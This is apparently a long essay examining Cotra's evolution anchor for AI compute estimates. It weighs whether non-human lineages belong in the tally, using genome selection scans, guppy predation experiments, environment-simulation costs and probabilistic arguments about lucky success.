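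This reply is a good reason to give ancestral fish some weight, but a weaker reason to give them full weight. Inheriting a gene from fish does not show that every fish lifetime was needed to produce it, and much of the selection on those fish must have acted on gills, scales and resistance to parasites.

The reply also changes the reason for leaving out the beetle. An ancestral fish and a beetle both evolved under selection for goals other than intelligence, but only the fish counts, because only it passed its genes to us. An octopus would be left out however intelligent it was. So descent alone separates the lineage from other animals here, and the argument from unrelated goals adds nothing. Whether descent is enough depends on whether other animals affected our evolution without being our ancestors, for example as predators or competitors.

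### Where selection acted in the genome

If selection on cognition was unusually strong in human ancestors, our genome might show signs of it. Geneticists look for such signs by comparing mutations that change the protein a gene encodes with silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged. dN is the rate of protein-changing differences between two species, and dS is the rate of silent ones, each adjusted for the number of places where such a difference could occur. Most genes have a dN/dS ratio well below 1, because most changes to a protein are harmful and selection removes them. A ratio above 1 is evidence of positive selection, meaning selection for new variants.

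*A Scan for Positively Selected Genes in the Genomes of Humans and Chimpanzees* (Nielsen, Bustamante and colleagues, 2005) applied this test to 8,079 genes from the two species. The ratio was above 1 in 733 of them, but only 35 were individually significant at the 5 percent level. Humans and chimpanzees are so similar that most genes have few differences to test.

The team then grouped genes by biological process. Of 133 categories, immune defence ranked highest for signs of positive selection, and the senses (especially smell) and sperm production also showed an excess. When the team grouped genes by the tissue in which they are most active, only the testes had an excess that remained significant after correction for the number of tissues tested. The 83 genes most active in the brain showed less evidence of positive selection than other genes (p = 0.035). The difference was clearer for genes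 at least twice as active in the brain as in blood (p = 0.0002).

Selection can favor genes for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as the sperm genes illustrate. Up to 75 percent of developing sperm cells self-destruct, which may be good for the animal. A mutation that lets a cell survive can spread even if it does nothing for the animal or slightly harms it, and later mutations may then spread because they undo the harm. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this conflict between cell and animal explains some of the positive selection they found.

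Viruses are another major source of selection. In *Viruses are a dominant driver of protein adaptation in mammals*, Enard, Cai and colleagues (2016) examined 9,900 proteins shared by all sequenced mammals, of which about 1,300 (13 percent) interact with viruses. They conservatively estimate that viruses drove close to 30 percent of the adaptive changes in the human versions of the shared proteins.

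So selection in the human lineage did go largely to traits other than intelligence, as Shulman and Bostrom's argument implies. The same is true of other animals, in which disease has also driven selection. *Immune genes are hotspots of shared positive selection across birds and mammals* (Shultz and Sackton, 2019) compared 11,000 genes across 39 bird species and found an excess of positive selection in immune genes there too, with the strongest overlap between birds and mammals in defences against viruses. *RNA-Interference Pathways Display High Rates of Adaptive Protein Evolution in Multiple Invertebrates* (2018) reports consistently fast adaptation in two antiviral genes, *AGO2* and *Dcr-2*, in insects.

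Chimpanzees allow the closest comparison. *CEGA* (2023) introduces a statistical method of the same name and uses it to compare the genomes of nine people and nine chimpanzees in some 2.4 million overlapping windows. The method flags 6,937 windows as targets of positive selection in the human line, overlapping 1,145 genes, and 7,446 in the chimpanzee line, overlapping 1,081 genes. The counts don't show how strong the selection was or which traits it favoured, but they give no sign that our ancestors underwent more selection than those of chimpanzees.

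### Why brain genes look quiet

Selection acted strongly on the brain, even though positive selection was scarce. *Systematic detection of brain protein-coding genes under positive selection during primate evolution* (Dumas, Malesys and Bourgeron, 2021) studied 11,667 human genes and their counterparts in other primates. It confirmed that genes for brain proteins are among the most strongly conserved, including those that work at synapses and those active in the prefrontal cortex. Conservation means that selection has kept removing changes, presumably because most changes to these proteins make the brain work worse. Such selection preserves existing abilities instead of creating new ones. However, several genes that can cause abnormally small or large heads, dyslexia or autism showed signs of positive selection.

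Other evidence suggests that selection favoured changes to the human brain quite recently. In *Recent Adaptive Events in Human Brain Revealed by Meta-Analysis*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2013) combined lists of positively selected genes from 27 earlier studies, which had reached conflicting conclusions about the brain. They sorted the genes by how they had been detected. Genes highly active in the central nervous system, especially in regions involved in cognition, were over-represented among those identified by scans of variation within living humans.

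This result and the comparisons between species could both be right if selection on the brain grew stronger late in human evolution. Variation among living people mainly reflects the recent past, while human–chimpanzee differences have accumulated since the two lineages split. But if selection did strengthen late, the period with good evidence for it would contain very little of the lineage's total computation.

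Selection may also have changed when and where genes are active, without changing the proteins. *Evolutionary Processes Acting on Candidate cis-Regulatory Regions in Humans* (2009) reports signs that adaptive changes in regulatory DNA, which controls gene activity, affected the fetal brain. The protein-coding parts of genes active in the fetal brain showed no such pattern in African Americans (p = 0.26) or European Americans (p = 0.78). Nielsen and colleagues had already suggested that the cognitive differences between humans and chimpanzees might come from gene activity, extra copies of genes, or changes in a few genes.

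A more basic limitation is that dN/dS tests work best when the same protein changes repeatedly, as immune proteins do in response to evolving viruses. A single mutation that prolonged brain growth could matter far more for intelligence and still leave the gene's dN/dS ratio well below 1. So these scans can't measure what share of selection acted on cognition, in humans or in any other animal. They do show that much of it acted on other things, and they offer little support for the idea that the human lineage was special in this respect for most of its history.

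### Cognition outside the human lineage

Behaviour is better evidence that selection favoured cognition in some animals outside the human lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Biologists call such independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

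The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. In the wild, crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, pass on patterns of tool use, and deceive one another to protect hidden food. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review arguing that elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, add dolphins to the list.

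None of this directly measures past selection. The energy brains use is a reason to expect little selection for intelligence, but it is also a reason to infer such selection where large brains have persisted. A lineage that keeps a large, energy-hungry brain over millions of generations must be getting some benefit from it, and in crows and elephants the obvious candidate is flexible behaviour. Octopuses also cast doubt on the claim that short lives make learning worthless, since they learn even though most live only a year or two.

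It is harder to judge how similar these animals' intelligence is to ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an animal may behave cleverly using algorithms that would not scale up to human-level intelligence. They compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to anything else. A sceptic could therefore accept that selection made crows cleverer and still give their computation little weight.

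The animals also share a common ancestor that had neurons, which according to Shulman and Bostrom evolved only once in Earth's history. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made large brains easier to evolve later. Elephants share much more of our inheritance than octopuses do, because their lineage split from ours only about 100 million years ago. Convergence shows that selection for complex cognition was not confined to human ancestors, but the odds of reaching *human-level* intelligence are a separate question.

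Adding only the cleverest large animals to the human lineage would increase the total modestly. If thirty other lineages had each performed as much neural computation as ours, under equally strong selection on cognition, the total would be 31 times L, or about one and a half orders of magnitude higher. B is probably six to eight orders of magnitude higher than L.

Insects could make a much bigger difference. In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman list honeybees with crows and octopuses as animals well known for complex brains and cognitive abilities. They compare 35 traits across 17 animal lineages to trace how such brains first arose in different branches. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, by Shulman and Bostrom's figures, and ants alone may account for 15 to 20 percent of the biomass of land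 animals.

Suppose that one insect in a thousand is an ant. There would then be 10¹⁶ ants, with 2.5 × 10²¹ neurons between them. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate that Cotra's figure for a nematode implies, 100 million years of ants come to

2.5 × 10²¹ neurons × 33 FLOP/s × 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁸ FLOP

This is more than a hundred times the middle estimate of 2 × 10³⁶ for the entire human lineage. The ant figure is probably too high, since ants may not have been this common throughout. Even so, if an ant's computation counts a tenth as much as an ancestor's, ants contribute more than our ancestors did.

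### Nematodes

Nematodes descend from the same worm-like ancestor as octopuses, crows and elephants. More than half a billion years later, the nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a honeybee has about 3,000 times as many. Whatever favoured larger brains in those other branches seems to have had no comparable effect in the lineage of *C. elegans*.

One well-studied species is weak evidence about a whole phylum, and even a small nervous system can be under selection. A mutation that disrupted a worm's ability to find food would soon disappear. But this kind of selection can keep a few hundred neurons working for hundreds of millions of years without ever favouring more complex cognition. Of all animal groups, this phylum has the strongest case for a weight near zero.

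That is a serious problem for Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP, because all of it comes from nematodes. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts as plausible her assumption that the smallest-brained animals perform about as much computation in total as the largest-brained ones. Even if that assumption is correct, it is of little use here, because it concerns how much computation nematodes perform, not whether any of it helped produce intelligence.

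Leaving out nematodes would barely change a count of the whole biosphere that includes insects, though, because nematodes together have only about 3 percent as many neurons as the animals in Shulman and Bostrom's count. Someone could therefore reject the animals Cotra counted and still get a larger total than hers.

### Weighting by selection on cognition

Instead of including or excluding whole groups, one could weight each animal population by how strongly selection acted on its cognition. If Cᵢ is the neural computation that population i performed and wᵢ is its weight, between 0 and 1, the total is the sum of wᵢCᵢ over all populations. With an average weight w_L for the human lineage and w_O for off-lineage animals, this becomes

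w_L × L + w_O × (B − L)

Dividing by w_L gives the earlier formula L + d × (B − L), with d = w_O/w_L. So the discount d on other animals depends on how much weaker selection for cognition was in them than in our ancestors. If selection was weak in both, d could be close to 1.

The table shows the effect of different weights, which are invented for illustration. L is 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and B is 6 × 10⁴² FLOP, the total for 10²⁵ neurons at the nematode rate.

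| Lineage weight | Average off-lineage weight | FLOP from the lineage | FLOP from other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 10³⁶ | 6 × 10⁴² |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁴¹ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

In the third row, selection on cognition is ten thousand times weaker outside the human lineage, yet other animals still contribute 300 times as much as our ancestors do. Our ancestors contribute more only in the last row, where selection is ten million times weaker outside the lineage.

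Filling in real weights would require measurements that nobody has. Animal breeders predict how a trait will change with the equation

R = h²S

S is the difference between a trait's average among the animals that breed and its average in the whole population, h² is the share of the trait's variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in the trait's average after one generation. If the breeding animals score 2 points above average on a test of problem-solving and h² is 0.3, the next generation should average 0.6 points higher than this one. Applying this to evolutionary history would require S and h² for populations that died out millions of years ago, and a test of cognition on which scores meant the same thing for a fish, an ant and an ape.

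Genomes can't easily show whether other animals were selected for intelligence, because a gene active in the brain may change for reasons unrelated to thinking. Enard and colleagues found that proteins that interact with viruses adapted faster than other proteins across all functional categories, including those with no immune function. Positive selection on a brain protein could therefore be a response to infection.

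The weights also depend on whether selection that conserves existing genes counts. If the weights measure all selection that affects cognition, including the removal of harmful mutations, even nematodes might score fairly high. Counting only selection for *new* cognitive abilities would put nematodes close to zero, but it might do the same to human ancestors during any long period when their brains hardly changed.

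An animal's weight in the anchor also depends on its surroundings, because the same nervous system might face strong selection for learning in a changeable habitat and almost none in a stable one. A neuron count doesn't measure this difference.

Better studies of crows, elephants or octopuses would do little to narrow the range, because the average off-lineage weight depends mostly on the animals that perform most of the computation. In Shulman and Bostrom's count, those animals are small and extremely numerous. Giving ordinary flies and beetles a weight of 10⁻³ rather than 10⁻⁹ changes the off-lineage contribution by six orders of magnitude, and the honeybee, the best-known clever insect, may be a poor guide to which weight is right for them.

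## Can what one lineage evolves help another?

Other animals have almost never passed useful genes to human ancestors, but they affected which of those ancestors survived. A leopard that hunts apes changes which apes breed, regardless of how intelligent the leopard is. So some animals outside the human lineage may belong in the total because of their effect on our ancestors, even if selection never favoured intelligence in them.

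### Why species do not pool their results

Counting the whole biosphere makes most sense if evolution was one massively parallel search. Computers searching in parallel usually share what they find, so each machine's work can improve the final result. If nature worked like this, a good design that arose in a beetle would be available to a primate, and the beetle's computation would count as part of the computation needed to evolve the primate.

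Programmers who use genetic algorithms sometimes split their candidates into separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy a few candidates from one island to another. Without the copying, each island is a separate search. Distant species are like islands without copying. Genes spread through reproduction, and a beetle can't breed with a primate, so a useful beetle mutation stays in beetles.

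Very little interbreeding is needed to connect two populations. Population geneticists measure separation with F_ST, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations instead of within them. In a simple model where N is the size of each population and m the fraction of it that arrives from elsewhere each generation,

F_ST ≈ 1 / (1 + 4Nm)

With one migrant per generation (Nm = 1), F_ST is only 0.2. With one migrant every thousand generations, it is 0.996, which is almost complete separation.

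That formula applies to mutations that neither help nor harm. Useful ones cross more easily. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of escaping early loss, so it needs to arrive about fifty times on average to become established. Even if it arrived only once every thousand generations, it would probably spread within 100,000 generations or so. Two branches can therefore keep sharing their best mutations for some time after they begin to separate, but the sharing ends permanently once they can no longer produce fertile hybrids.

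### Interbreeding with close relatives

The best-known exceptions are the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, an extinct group that geneticists identified from DNA in a Siberian cave. Their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago, yet people with ancestry from outside Africa typically get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and some people in New Guinea get a few percent more from Denisovans. Some of this DNA was useful, such as a variant of the gene *EPAS1* that helps many Tibetans live at high altitude and probably came from Denisovans. Selection seems to have removed much of the rest.

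These relatives were testing brains much like ours, and successful variants could reach us, so they have a good claim to a place in the lineage-only tally L. They would add little to it. Suppose each group had 100,000 members, which is generous given how little genetic variety Neanderthals had, and lasted 500,000 years. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per human brain, the two groups together performed

2 × 10⁵ individuals × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 3 × 10³³ FLOP

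This is about a tenth of the low estimate for the lineage and less than a five-hundredth of the middle one.

Similar exchanges probably happened after many earlier splits. But even if ten sister populations, each as large as the ancestral one, had been exchanging genes with our ancestors at every moment since the first neurons, L would rise only elevenfold, and most of the gap between L and the whole-biosphere total B would remain.

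### Genes that jump, and the case of Arc

Genes occasionally move between species that can't interbreed, a process biologists call horizontal transfer. Smelt appear to have acquired an antifreeze gene from herring. A piece of parasitic DNA called BovB occurs in both cattle and snakes, and ticks may have carried it between the ancestors of cattle and snakes. Such transfers are common among bacteria but rare among animals, and much of the DNA that moves between animals is good at copying itself but does nothing for its host.

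Some of this DNA later becomes useful. The gene *Arc*, for example, descends from a retrotransposon, a virus-like element that copies itself around the genome. Active neurons switch *Arc* on, and mice without it can learn but fail to form lasting memories. Its protein still assembles into shells like those of a virus, which can carry genetic messages between neurons. The element probably took on its new role in an early ancestor of land vertebrates. Flies have a similar gene, which seems to have arisen separately from a related element.

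So an important part of mammalian memory began as something that evolved outside any brain. This does not support counting other animals' brains. The element evolved the ability to build shells because shells helped it copy itself, and no animal had to think, learn or remember anything for that to happen. If the element came from another animal, that animal was only its host. Our own ancestors later evolved to use *Arc* in memory, and L already includes their computation.

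The gene for a protein that helps vertebrate eyes recycle their light-sensitive pigment seems to have come from bacteria, which have no neurons, so it doesn't support counting other animals either. Horizontal transfer would justify counting them only if our ancestors had acquired genes whose value had been tested in other animals' brains, and there is no well-established example of this.

### Guppies and their predators

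Other animals could also have contributed without passing on any genes. Predators, prey and rivals make up much of an animal's environment, so they are part of the fitness function. The most direct experiments on whether predators can favour larger brains use guppies, small fish from the streams of Trinidad.

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) used guppies they had bred for brain size. They started with three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs. Because they had to kill the parents to weigh their brains, they first let each pair produce at least two broods. They ranked the pairs by brain size relative to body length, then bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the top fifth and a small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom fifth.

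After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the lines, while body size was the same. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 percent, and the number of neurons differed by 11.9 percent. Brain size changed this fast partly because it is highly heritable in guppies (h² around 0.63).

The large-brained guppies had smaller guts and about 15 percent fewer offspring. The benefits of their larger brains are less certain. Large-brained females did better in a learning test that involved telling quantities apart, but the biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In a later test where females had to keep relearning which choice earned a reward, brain size did not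 predict how they learned.

To see whether the larger brains helped with survival, the team built six artificial streams of about three square metres each, with shallows where a predator could not hunt. Each stream held 800 guppies, divided equally by sex and brain size and marked with coloured tags. About 99 percent survived the first six weeks. The team then added one pike cichlid, a fish that ambushes and stalks guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week. These are the average shares still alive at week 20:

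| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Large-brained females survived 13.5 percent longer on average. The difference between the two groups of males was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Large-brained males in these lines are also more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues suspect this made them easier for the cichlid to spot.

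For females, the gain in survival almost balanced the loss in offspring. A large-brained female was 1.15 times as likely to survive to week 20 as a small-brained one and had 0.85 times as many offspring, and multiplying the two gives 0.98. This calculation is crude because it treats 13 weeks with a predator as a whole life, and the fish had nearly as much food as they could eat. But it shows how the presence of one other species could determine whether selection favours a larger brain. Without the cichlid, only the loss in offspring remains, so selection should favour smaller brains.

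That prediction failed in the wild. In 2008 and 2009, biologists moved guppies from a stream with pike cichlids to four streams without them. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases in relative brain*, compared descendants that were collected eight or nine years later and then bred in the laboratory for at least two generations. They expected smaller brains, but fish from two of the streams had brains about 12 percent heavier for their body size than fish from the original stream. The differences for the other two populations, +6.3 and −1.9 percent, were not statistically significant.

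Mitchell and colleagues conclude that selection on brain size was probably weak or inconsistent in the new streams. They suggest that plentiful food in the first years may have made it easier to meet the energy needs of large brains. Selection could still be strong where predators are common, but testing that would require adding predators to populations that had lived without them.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to other species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was wary of extending the breeding results beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

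### Did arms races build brains?

Predators and prey, like parasites and their hosts, can keep responding to each other's improvements in an evolutionary arms race. If cleverer predators favoured cleverer prey, and cleverer prey favoured still cleverer predators, then animals outside our lineage might have driven much of the growth of our ancestors' brains.

Several findings fit this idea. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* cites fossil evidence that hoofed mammals in arms races with carnivores evolved larger brains than hoofed mammals that were not. It also describes an analysis of 623 predator–prey pairs of fish, in which predators with relatively large brains tended to eat prey with relatively large brains. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* reports that wild female guppies had larger brains where predatory prawns were more abundant.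 However, these are correlations, and the effects depend on the predator. Guppies had a larger optic tectum, a region that processes vision, where wolf fish were more abundant, and smaller olfactory bulbs where acara cichlids were more abundant.

The evidence closest to our own lineage comes from Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). He compared 31 pairs of living primate species or genera and found that increases in brain size went with larger groups, which he regards as a defence against predators. He argues that living in large groups selected for larger brains because it requires keeping track of many relationships. Only species that adopted a diet with more fruit could evolve substantially larger brains. He thinks hominins followed a similar path.

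If he is right, the big cats that hunted our ancestors are part of the reason we have large brains. But he measures danger indirectly, by how much a species lives on the ground, because counts of kills reflect only the danger that animals failed to avoid. Ground-living species differ from tree-dwellers in other ways too.

Other research casts doubt on the role of predators. *Annual variation in predation risk is related to the direction of selection* notes that some recent studies found the opposite of the expected pattern, others found no relationship, and direct evidence of natural selection on cognitive traits is rare. *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences* found no sign that heavier predation on young Trinidadian killifish had changed adult brain size. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization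 in vertebrates*, attribute differences in relative brain size among vertebrates largely to body temperature and parental investment, because warm bodies and well-provisioned young make large brains easier to support.

Habitat may matter more than social behaviour for brain size in octopuses and their relatives. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex. They found no such link with social behaviour. This is also a correlation, and other animals are part of what makes a habitat rich.

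Predation evidently favours larger brains in some circumstances, but the evidence does not establish that arms races were the main cause of brain growth, either in general or in our lineage. Even if they were, that would not mean every animal's computation was needed.

### Two ledgers

It helps to record two kinds of computation in separate ledgers. The search ledger contains the computation of brains under selection whose successful variants we could inherit. This is L, plus a little for relatives that interbred with our ancestors. The environment ledger contains the computation of animals that influenced that selection, such as predators, prey and rivals.

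The guppy experiment had both animals that could be replaced and animals that couldn't. At week 15, the team replaced a pike cichlid that was hiding and hardly eating with another cichlid, and the experiment continued. Replacing the surviving guppies with new ones would have destroyed the result. For short tests, even a model predator with no neurons can work. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* used one, and the guppies still moved to avoid it.

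DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) shows how computation on the environment ledger can add to the total needed to train an AI system. StarCraft has three playable races, and DeepMind trained one main agent for each. A system that practises only against itself can forget how to beat older strategies, so DeepMind also trained nine "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the other players. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. The main agents also played against frozen copies of earlier players, which no longer learned but still took some computation to run.

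Suppose someone wants only AlphaStar's main agent for one race. Training that agent used a twelfth of the chips. The exploiters it trained against passed none of their neural-network weights to it, but it might have been a much weaker player without them, so their training should count too. This is a good argument against the strictest lineage-only tally, but it supports counting only opponents, not everything that was running at the time. Nobody would include the computation used by a chess program that never played AlphaStar, and many animals had about as little to do with our ancestors.

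Someone rerunning evolution would need computation for both the lineage and its environment, but could often replace parts of the environment with something that takes less computation. Insects pollinate many of the plants whose fruit primates eat, so if Dunbar is right about fruit, bees may have been essential to the growth of primate brains. A programmer could leave out the bees and put fruit on the trees. Similarly, parasitic worms weakened or killed some of our ancestors, but a rule that occasionally makes an animal ill might have the same effect without simulating the worms' neurons.

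Rivals and predators that adapt are harder to replace. A predator that always attacks in the same way can't sustain an arms race, so at least some opponents would need brains that evolve or learn. If each ancestor's survival depended on the behaviour of a hundred other animals, each performing as much computation as the ancestor did, the environment ledger would be 100 times L, or 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP using the middle estimate for the lineage. That is still more than four orders of magnitude below a biosphere count that includes insects at the nematode rate.

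A defender of the whole-biosphere tally can answer that those hundred animals had predators, prey and rivals of their own. If each depended on a hundred others, and so on, three steps would reach a million times L, which is close to the whole biosphere. This holds only if influence passes along the chain without weakening and the animals at each step are all different. Neither seems likely, since neighbouring animals share many of the same predators and prey, but nobody has measured how quickly the influence fades.

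In the formula L + d × (B − L), the discount d is now the share of off-lineage computation that made a difference to our ancestors, multiplied by the fraction of the original computation that a substitute needs. If one part in ten thousand made a difference and a substitute needs a thousandth of the original computation, d is 10⁻⁷. If B is seven orders of magnitude larger than L, the environment would take about as much computation as the search.

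### Who needs a detailed world?

Sempere's main objection to Cotra's estimate was that it omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in a comment under his post that Cotra's total is large enough to absorb it. If the neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, adding another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment doesn't noticeably change the result.

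The Earth's surface area is 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so this budget allows about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre. Each 10-by-10-metre square could have 10¹² FLOP/s, which Kokotajlo compares to a high-end graphics card. He thinks this would probably be enough for a detailed simulation of physics. A programmer could also reduce the compute needed by simulating a smaller planet or using less compute on empty areas.

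Each creature's share of the same budget depends on which animals are counted. With 10²¹ nematodes, each worm gets only a few thousand FLOP/s to simulate its surroundings. Giving every worm a modest graphics card, at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, would raise the total by about seven orders of magnitude. But Kokotajlo doesn't think the worms matter much, and would rather give a card to each human-sized creature. With ten billion of those, the budget allows around 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

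Sempere was not fully persuaded, because animals and objects would have to move between squares, and the world would have to stay consistent when the programmer used less computation on empty areas. The simulation might also be hard to run in parallel.

Counting only the human lineage creates another difficulty, because simulating the environment then takes far more compute than simulating the brains. Kokotajlo's environment takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is less than the 10²⁵ FLOP/s of neural computation, but nearly all of that neural computation comes from the worms he would neglect. The middle estimate for the lineage averages only about 10²⁰ FLOP/s over 600 million years, so the environment would take 40,000 times as much compute as the brains. Over the whole period it comes to 8 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, almost as much as Cotra's original total. A lineage-only rerun therefore saves much less compute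 than it seems to unless the programmer also simulates only the places where ancestors live. With one card of 10¹² FLOP/s per ancestor, the environment would take a thousandth as much compute as a human brain, but at least ten times as much as a fish's.

Such savings require knowing which other organisms matter. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the simplest environment that could produce intelligent life and made little progress. One idea was to include only the detail that humans, or the ancestor with the keenest senses, could perceive. But this would leave out microorganisms and other organisms that influenced human evolution even though no ancestor could see them. They found no principled way to separate relevant organisms from irrelevant ones.

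Their example also shows that a count of neural computation can leave out organisms that were relevant to our evolution and include ones that weren't. A microbe that killed many of our ancestors adds nothing to either tally because it has no neurons, while a beetle that never affected them adds to B.

Ahuja and Schmidt also gave up because replacing animals with substitutes weakens the evolution anchor's appeal, which is that it starts from something that actually happened. Each time a programmer replaces an animal with something that needs less computation, the estimate depends less on what evolution used and more on a guess about what would have been enough.

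## Do lineages that never reached human intelligence count as failed attempts?

Other lineages count as failed attempts to the extent that ours succeeded by luck. If almost any lineage would have reached human-level intelligence in the same circumstances, the computation of one lineage is a fair estimate of the computation needed. If only one in a million would have, someone rerunning evolution should expect to run about a million lineages to get one success. This is the best reason to count the whole biosphere, because it applies even to animals that never affected our ancestors.

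### The winning ticket

Someone buys a lottery ticket for $2 and wins. If one ticket in ten million wins, the expected cost of a win is $20 million, so the $2 the winner paid is a bad guide for anyone who wants to win next time.

The lineage-only tally L leaves out every lineage that never reached human intelligence. Half a billion years ago, nobody could have told which of the small animals on the seabed would have descendants as intelligent as humans. People identified the human lineage much later, by tracing their ancestry back from the one species in which the search had succeeded. A programmer rerunning evolution would not know which lineage to simulate, so the compute budget has to cover the unsuccessful ones too.

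Lineages can count as failed attempts at human intelligence even though none of them was trying to become human. In the same way, it makes sense to ask how many tosses it takes for a coin to land heads, although the coin isn't trying to. The term may still seem odd for beetles, which have done very well.

### What a success costs

Let c be the computation in one attempt and q the success chance per lineage, meaning the probability that one lineage, started from a given ancestor, reaches human-level intelligence in the time available. The first attempt costs c. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the search is back where it started. The expected cost E therefore satisfies

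E = c + (1 − q)E

which gives E = c/q. If one lineage in four succeeds, a success costs four attempts on average.

We can compare this with the two tallies by setting c equal to L and supposing that the biosphere consists of N lineages that each performed as much computation as ours, so that B = N × L. With the middle estimate of 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP for L and 6 × 10⁴² FLOP for B, N is three million.

| Success chance per lineage | Expected cost of a success (FLOP) | Compared with the tallies |
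|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10³⁶ | Equal to L |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 1,000 times L |
| 1 in 3 million | 6 × 10⁴² | Equal to B |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 × 10⁴⁸ | About 300,000 times B |

So each tally assumes a different degree of luck. Counting only the lineage assumes that q is close to 1, and counting the whole biosphere assumes that q is about 1/N. If q is smaller than 1/N, even B is too low. In the formula L + d × (B − L), the discount d is about 1/(Nq) when q is small, so it exceeds 1 when the expected number of successes per biosphere is below 1.

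These costs are averages, and a search can be unlucky. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use the standard formula for the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 1/N and a large N, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take three biospheres.

### What one success reveals about q

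As far as anyone knows, exactly one lineage on Earth has succeeded. Write λ for Nq, the expected number of successes per biosphere. If the attempts are independent and N is large, the chance of exactly one success is λe^(−λ), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of exactly one success, given at least one:

λ / (e^λ − 1)

| Expected successes λ | Chance of exactly one | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
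|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The right-hand column is the natural one to use if nobody would be here to count successes without at least one. Its values fall quickly as λ grows. With three million lineages, λ = 10 means q is only one in 300,000, yet the chance of exactly one success in that column is already down to one in 2,200. If q were close to 1, Earth should have about three million species as intelligent as humans. On these assumptions, the lineage-only tally is far too low.

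A lone success counts against a large q but sets no lower limit on it. As λ shrinks from 1 to a millionth, the chance of exactly one success rises only from 0.58 to almost 1. Observing exactly one success therefore raises the odds of the smaller value over the larger one by a factor of only 1.7, which is hardly any evidence. So a lone success can't show that the whole-biosphere tally is high enough.

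### Unfinished and pre-empted attempts

Some lineages that haven't reached human-level intelligence may just need more time. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If reaching that level typically took 700 million years from the first neurons, nearly every lineage would look like a failure after 600 million. The fact that one lineage got there first doesn't show that the others couldn't get there later.

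Humans have also made a second success less likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have caused mass extinctions, which they take to include all other hominids, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to succeed usually blocks the rest, most civilisations will be the only one on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily. The chance of exactly one success, given at least one, would then be close to 1 for almost any λ, and seeing only one success would no longer be evidence against a large q.

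Biologists have described this pattern for other innovations. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues discuss "priority effects", in which the first species to arrive somewhere keeps others out. They suggest human-like intelligence might have evolved several times among hominins, or even primates generally, before humans drove the other lineages to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

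Even if the first success pre-empted later ones, λ can't be arbitrarily large, because the first success came too late. If 1,000 successes were expected at random times over 600 million years, the first should have come after about 600,000 years, but it took a thousand times as long. Shulman makes the same point about the whole planet: intelligence in the first 1 percent of Earth's habitable period would have suggested that it evolves very easily, but it appeared about four fifths of the way through.

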